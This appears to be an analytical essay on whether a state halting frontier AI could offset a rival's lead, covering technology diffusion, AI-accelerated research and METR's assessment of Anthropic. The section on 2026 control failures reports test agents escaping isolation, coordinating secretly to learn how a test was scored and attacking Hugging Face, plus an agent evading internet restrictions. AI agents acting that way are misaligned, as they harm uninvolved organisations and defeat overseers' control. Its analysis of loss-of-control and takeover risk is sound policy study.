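Even if the rival's agents are as good as Sytsma assumes, its firms still have to put them to work. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this step has mattered more than invention in past contests between states. In his view, the country that gains most from a technology useful in almost every industry, such as electricity, is the one that adopts it most widely, whether or not it led in inventing it.

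One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany had the most impressive new industry of the period, chemicals, and by 1913 its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. American scientists were well behind, but American manufacturers had adopted machine tools that cut metal to exact sizes, which made parts interchangeable. The method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and engineering societies agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so a technique that worked in one factory could easily be used in another. Ding credits this broad base of ordinary engineering skill with helping the United States overtake Britain as the leading economic power.

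A halting state could try to do the same with AI. It could train nurses, mechanics and civil servants to use the tools it has, agree on common data formats, and help small firms adopt software that large ones already use.

American factories, however, could use the best machine tools in the world and kept improving them, whereas the halting state would be spreading an older technology than its rival's. If the old tools raise output by 10% wherever firms use them and the rival's agents raise it by 40%, the halting state would gain only 10% even if every firm used the tools perfectly. The rival would match that gain once its agents had reached a quarter of its economy. The halting state can therefore stay ahead by making better use of older tools only while its rival is slow to adopt agents, and it has less time to do so as those agents improve.

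### AI as a normal technology

For the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the central question is how slow the rival will be. They expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades and recommends that governments promote diffusion and make society more resilient.

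A review in the law journal Jotwell illustrates the three stages in their argument with legal work. Training a better language model is invention, and building a legal research program around it is innovation. The last stage, diffusion, requires law firms to take up the program in large numbers, and this is mostly still to come. Faster invention does little to speed up diffusion, because firms have to change their procedures, and clients and courts have to accept the results. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that no one can predict a technology's effects on society from the technology alone. For example, few people foresaw the rise of AI companions, while many warned of AI-manipulated elections that have not materialised.

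Electricity is the usual precedent. Factories had electric motors for decades before economists could see the effect on productivity, because the largest gains came only after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around the motors. In a later paper, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), Sytsma writes that AI may follow the pattern of electricity and the internet, which took time to affect the whole economy.

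### How far AI has spread

People have adopted AI much faster than they adopted those technologies. Anthropic's (2025) report on how people use its models cites a finding that 40% of American employees use AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier. The internet took about five years to reach a level of adoption that AI reached in two.

Agents are less widely used. In the Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, almost a quarter of companies said they were using agents at least moderately. The survey covered only companies that already used AI, so the share of all companies must be lower. Many of the surveyed companies were giving more workers access to AI tools and moving projects from trials into full use. None of these figures measures output. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email is using AI at work, but the company may produce no more as a result.

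Even Anthropic, which sells AI, writes that firms usually start by using it for a narrow set of tasks and need time to restructure their operations before they get the most from it. In its view, AI is following the same pattern as twentieth-century technologies, but faster and more intensely.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a rival with better models will gain little from them until its firms have reorganised, however many people use them. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that, based on the history of electricity, we should expect slow gains at first even from a technology that later transforms the economy. A modest early effect would therefore be weak evidence about the rival's advantage 20 years later.

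### Agents that help themselves spread

The same paper describes a more serious objection. Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to do all the work of putting them to use, such as redesigning factories for electric motors. A highly capable agent might do that work itself by learning how an organisation operates, fitting in with its habits and removing obstacles to its own use.

In a law firm, such an agent could read past cases, learn the partners' preferences and connect itself to the old filing system without a long software project. That would remove much of the delay firms face today. The agent could not by itself persuade clients to share confidential papers, change a court's rules on who may sign a document, or take legal responsibility for a mistake. New firms that ran almost entirely on agents might avoid the retraining that existing firms need, but they would still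 need the same clients and court permission.

Governments control many of these remaining barriers, and a rival that believed it was in a race could remove them. It could change liability rules, order its ministries to use agents and give agents access to public records. It could do less about factories, power stations and clinical trials, which take time to build or run. The halting state should therefore expect to lose its adoption advantage first in office work and software, and to keep it longest in industries where physical construction and safety checks limit how fast adoption can happen.

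## AI that speeds up AI research, and whether a rival can use it

A rival's agents might also do AI research. Each new model would then help build the next, and the rival's lead could widen faster every year. A state that halted under the MIRI draft or ControlAI's rules could not do the same, because both forbid such research. This is the strongest argument that narrow and tool AI could not offset the rival's lead for long. But it holds only if AI does speed up its own development and the rival can control the resulting models.

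### The Amadori model

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens (2025) modelled what states would do if AI advanced quickly and no international agreement restrained it. Miotti also helped to write ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*. Geopolitical forecasts normally have to weigh many factors at once, but the four authors think this case is simpler, because access to the best AI would outweigh almost everything else. They reason as follows:

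1. AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research.
2. Whoever has the best AI then also improves it fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow.
3. At some point the advantage becomes decisive, meaning that the leader can overpower every other state.
4. The great powers see this coming and race for superintelligence, with heavy government support.

The race ends with one state dominating the rest, with people permanently losing control of AI, or with a major war. War is likely if the lagging powers can see or predict the leader's progress, because they know that waiting will only make their position worse. Smaller states can do little except ally with a great power and hope that it wins. This strategy has been called the "Vassal's Wager", because a state that chose it would have no recourse against its patron afterwards.

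A state that halts frontier development would be choosing to become a laggard. On this model, hardened networks and hidden submarines would protect it for a while, but the rival would eventually use its AI to find a way around them. Attacking the rival's data centres early would be one of the halting state's few strong options.

Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that middle powers such as Japan and India may never catch up if AI development continues to need huge amounts of energy, computing and money, and if AI can rapidly improve itself. However, Segal does not assume that superintelligence will be achieved.

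### The assumptions behind it

Amadori and colleagues themselves state the most important condition, which is that AI becomes able to automate AI research before progress levels off. If it doesn't, no single factor decides the outcome any more, and they find the future much harder to predict. They would still worry about new weapons, mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of power.

Automation alone would not make progress accelerate, because the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to make its AI researchers twice as productive. If the next doubling takes one and a half times as much research, the improved researchers finish it in

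12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months,

and the one after that in under seven. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, they need 18 months and then 27. The rival would pull away from a halting state in both cases, since the halting state's general models do not improve at all. The difference is whether the halting state's time to adapt keeps shrinking.

The model also assumes that better AI quickly becomes power over other states. Drug trials, factory construction and nuclear deterrence are reasons to doubt this, at least in the early years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that sees AI as a "standard" technological race, in which countries compete for ordinary economic and strategic reasons. A feedback loop in AI research would not refute this view, because an AI system can get much better at AI research without any factory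 being built sooner.

Finally, a state can dominate others with its AI only if it controls that AI. Amadori and colleagues include failure to control it among the ways the race could end.

### Time horizons and research interns

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The headline time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR first estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the trend for models released since 2024 at a doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

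These are nearly all coding tasks, and a 50% success rate is low for work that nobody checks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success in December 2025, but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the same curve continued, its horizon at 95% would be about two minutes. The test covered only 14 samples, and METR thought the upper limit of its estimate, more than 20 hours, was probably noise. By May 2026 the best model had reached 16 hours, and METR considered any result above that unreliable with its existing tasks. The horizons therefore show that models improved quickly up to early 2026, but not whether progress has sped up since.

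AI companies have begun to measure research automation directly. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the work Claude led took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with the rest, so the true effect could be larger.

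In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Choosing a good question and judging the answer seem to be harder to automate than the work in between. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on one of the papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and the makers of both models have released better ones since.

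### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold for AI's contribution to its research, the point at which AI helps it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development much more closely. In a public report in August 2026, it said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. In September, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold acceleration, according to the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

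METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

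The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

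Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gave little weight to employees' self-reports. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true and the company as a whole worked only twice as fast, Amdahl's law implies that about 45% of the work had not sped up. Waiting for experiments to finish could account for some of that, but the employees may have overestimated their gains.

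Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this decision on the models it expects to build, and that in the system card for its newest released model, dated 9 November, it says that model has not met the threshold. The September finding is therefore out of date as a description of the company, though not clearly wrong about the model it described.

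### A faster pace or a loop

A company can double its pace once without starting a loop. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025, but in a strong loop the rate would keep increasing. METR saw signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, but one year of data is too little to tell whether such a loop has begun.

Something other than automated research may have caused the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted at the time that a research loop had caused an earlier jump in Anthropic's results. Todd considered whether the company had been catching up, or had used unusually more computation for one model, an increase it could not repeat at the same rate. AI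 might also have been learning general skills that help with many tasks at once.

METR has since ruled out faster growth in training computation as an explanation for the present speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. But the AI mostly assists human researchers. According to its report, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change.

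Even if AI's contribution to research stays constant, it makes a large difference for a halting state. A rival working at twice the old pace for five years would make ten years' worth of progress. Without the part of the speedup that METR attributes to AI, it would work at 1.2 times the old pace and make six years' worth. If the pace started at twice the old one and doubled every year, the total would be 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 years' worth. These are years of progress on benchmarks, which don't translate directly into military or economic power. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and is not confident.

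A halting state would also have trouble finding out which of these cases it was facing. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only from the unreleased models. METR had an invitation, data and interviews, and still could only narrow its estimate to between 1.3 and 3. A foreign intelligence agency would have much less information. In the Amadori model, this secrecy makes a pre-emptive war less likely, but it also means a halting state could be surprised.

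### A rival that has been following the leader

The evidence from Anthropic may not apply to a rival in another country. According to Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had about 15%. A Chinese laboratory with equally good research agents could run fewer of them and test fewer of their ideas.

Chinese developers also gain a lot from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods already shown to work, and hear about ideas through publications and gossip. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

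If the United States halted, its lead would certainly end, because Chinese laboratories could still copy its last models until they caught up. After that they would have to make advances without newer American models to copy, and would probably progress more slowly than before. ChinaTalk considers a slowdown rather than a full halt, and concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it.

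Automated research weakens this protection, because a rival whose AI generates good research ideas has less need to copy a leader. The protection also does nothing for a state that was already behind when it halted. If China halted and the United States continued, for example, the United States would lose very little.

### Failures of control in 2026

A rival gains from its AI only as long as the AI does what the rival wants. That can change quickly, as OpenAI found in July 2026. It was testing the hacking skills of 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from each other. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and found that the agents had shared messages and files on an unauthorised board. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.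 Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. In September an agent in another training run got around the restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

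These failures delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, but it kept its lead in capability. AISI published its Zero Energy results about nine weeks after news of the shelving, and in them the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was much faster than GPT-6 Astra. Even if an army refuses to use a model that oversteps its orders, a laboratory can still learn from that model and train a successor.

A rival cannot count on keeping unreliable research agents contained just because it never releases them, even if it owns the computers they run on and can record everything that happens there. The July attack began in a test, and the September breach began in a training run.

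### What control would cost a rival

Precautions also take time. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the delay. Six weeks matters much less against a state that has halted frontier development, because a rival that lost six weeks every year would still make 88% of the progress it would otherwise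 have made.

No one outside the company can confirm even that much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original date, and only Anthropic will decide when its precautions are good enough. A state that halts development would have even less reason to rely on a foreign government's promise to be careful.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to make future models more capable, and Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. How much the longer wait would slow a rival depends on how quickly it builds each generation of models. Suppose a generation takes six months, and all other work stops during the wait. Each generation then takes eight or nine months, and progress slows by a quarter to a third. If the rival's agents cut the six months to two, the same wait would slow progress by half or more. Older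 models would keep working during the wait, so the real loss would be smaller, but careful checking still slows a developer most when AI is speeding up its research the most. A rival that skips the checks keeps its speed but, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, has less and less time to find out whether each model is safe before that model helps to build the next.

Commentators disagree about how long a careful rival would have to wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices and a slower pace. He rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American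 lead over China. He proposes that the United States pause AI research now, negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as it safely can if China insists on racing.

If Amodei is right, the need for control delays a rival by perhaps a year or two, and the halting state can use that time to harden its networks and disperse its forces. If Lifland is right, a rival that insists on control could not safely use its most advanced AI for many years, which would be a real offset to its advantage. But the halting state would depend on the rival's caution. A government that feared losing the race might accept far more risk than Lifland would and still get years of useful work from its agents before anything went badly wrong.

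### Harm to the halting state

Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the attack on it. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Companies worldwide share software and hosting services, so a halting state would be exposed to a rival's mistakes as well as its deliberate attacks. Patching quickly and separating networks would help against both, but deterrence would help only against deliberate attacks, because a threat of retaliation does not restrain an agent its owner has lost track of.

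A worse failure, in which humanity loses control of AI altogether, could destroy the rival's advantage without helping the halting state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of this danger, along with unstable crises and one state dominating the rest. In the Amadori model, humanity may not survive a loss of control, whichever state caused it. The danger gives a rival's leaders a reason to join the halt, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues on such grounds that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. But that reason protects the halting state only if those leaders believe the danger is real.
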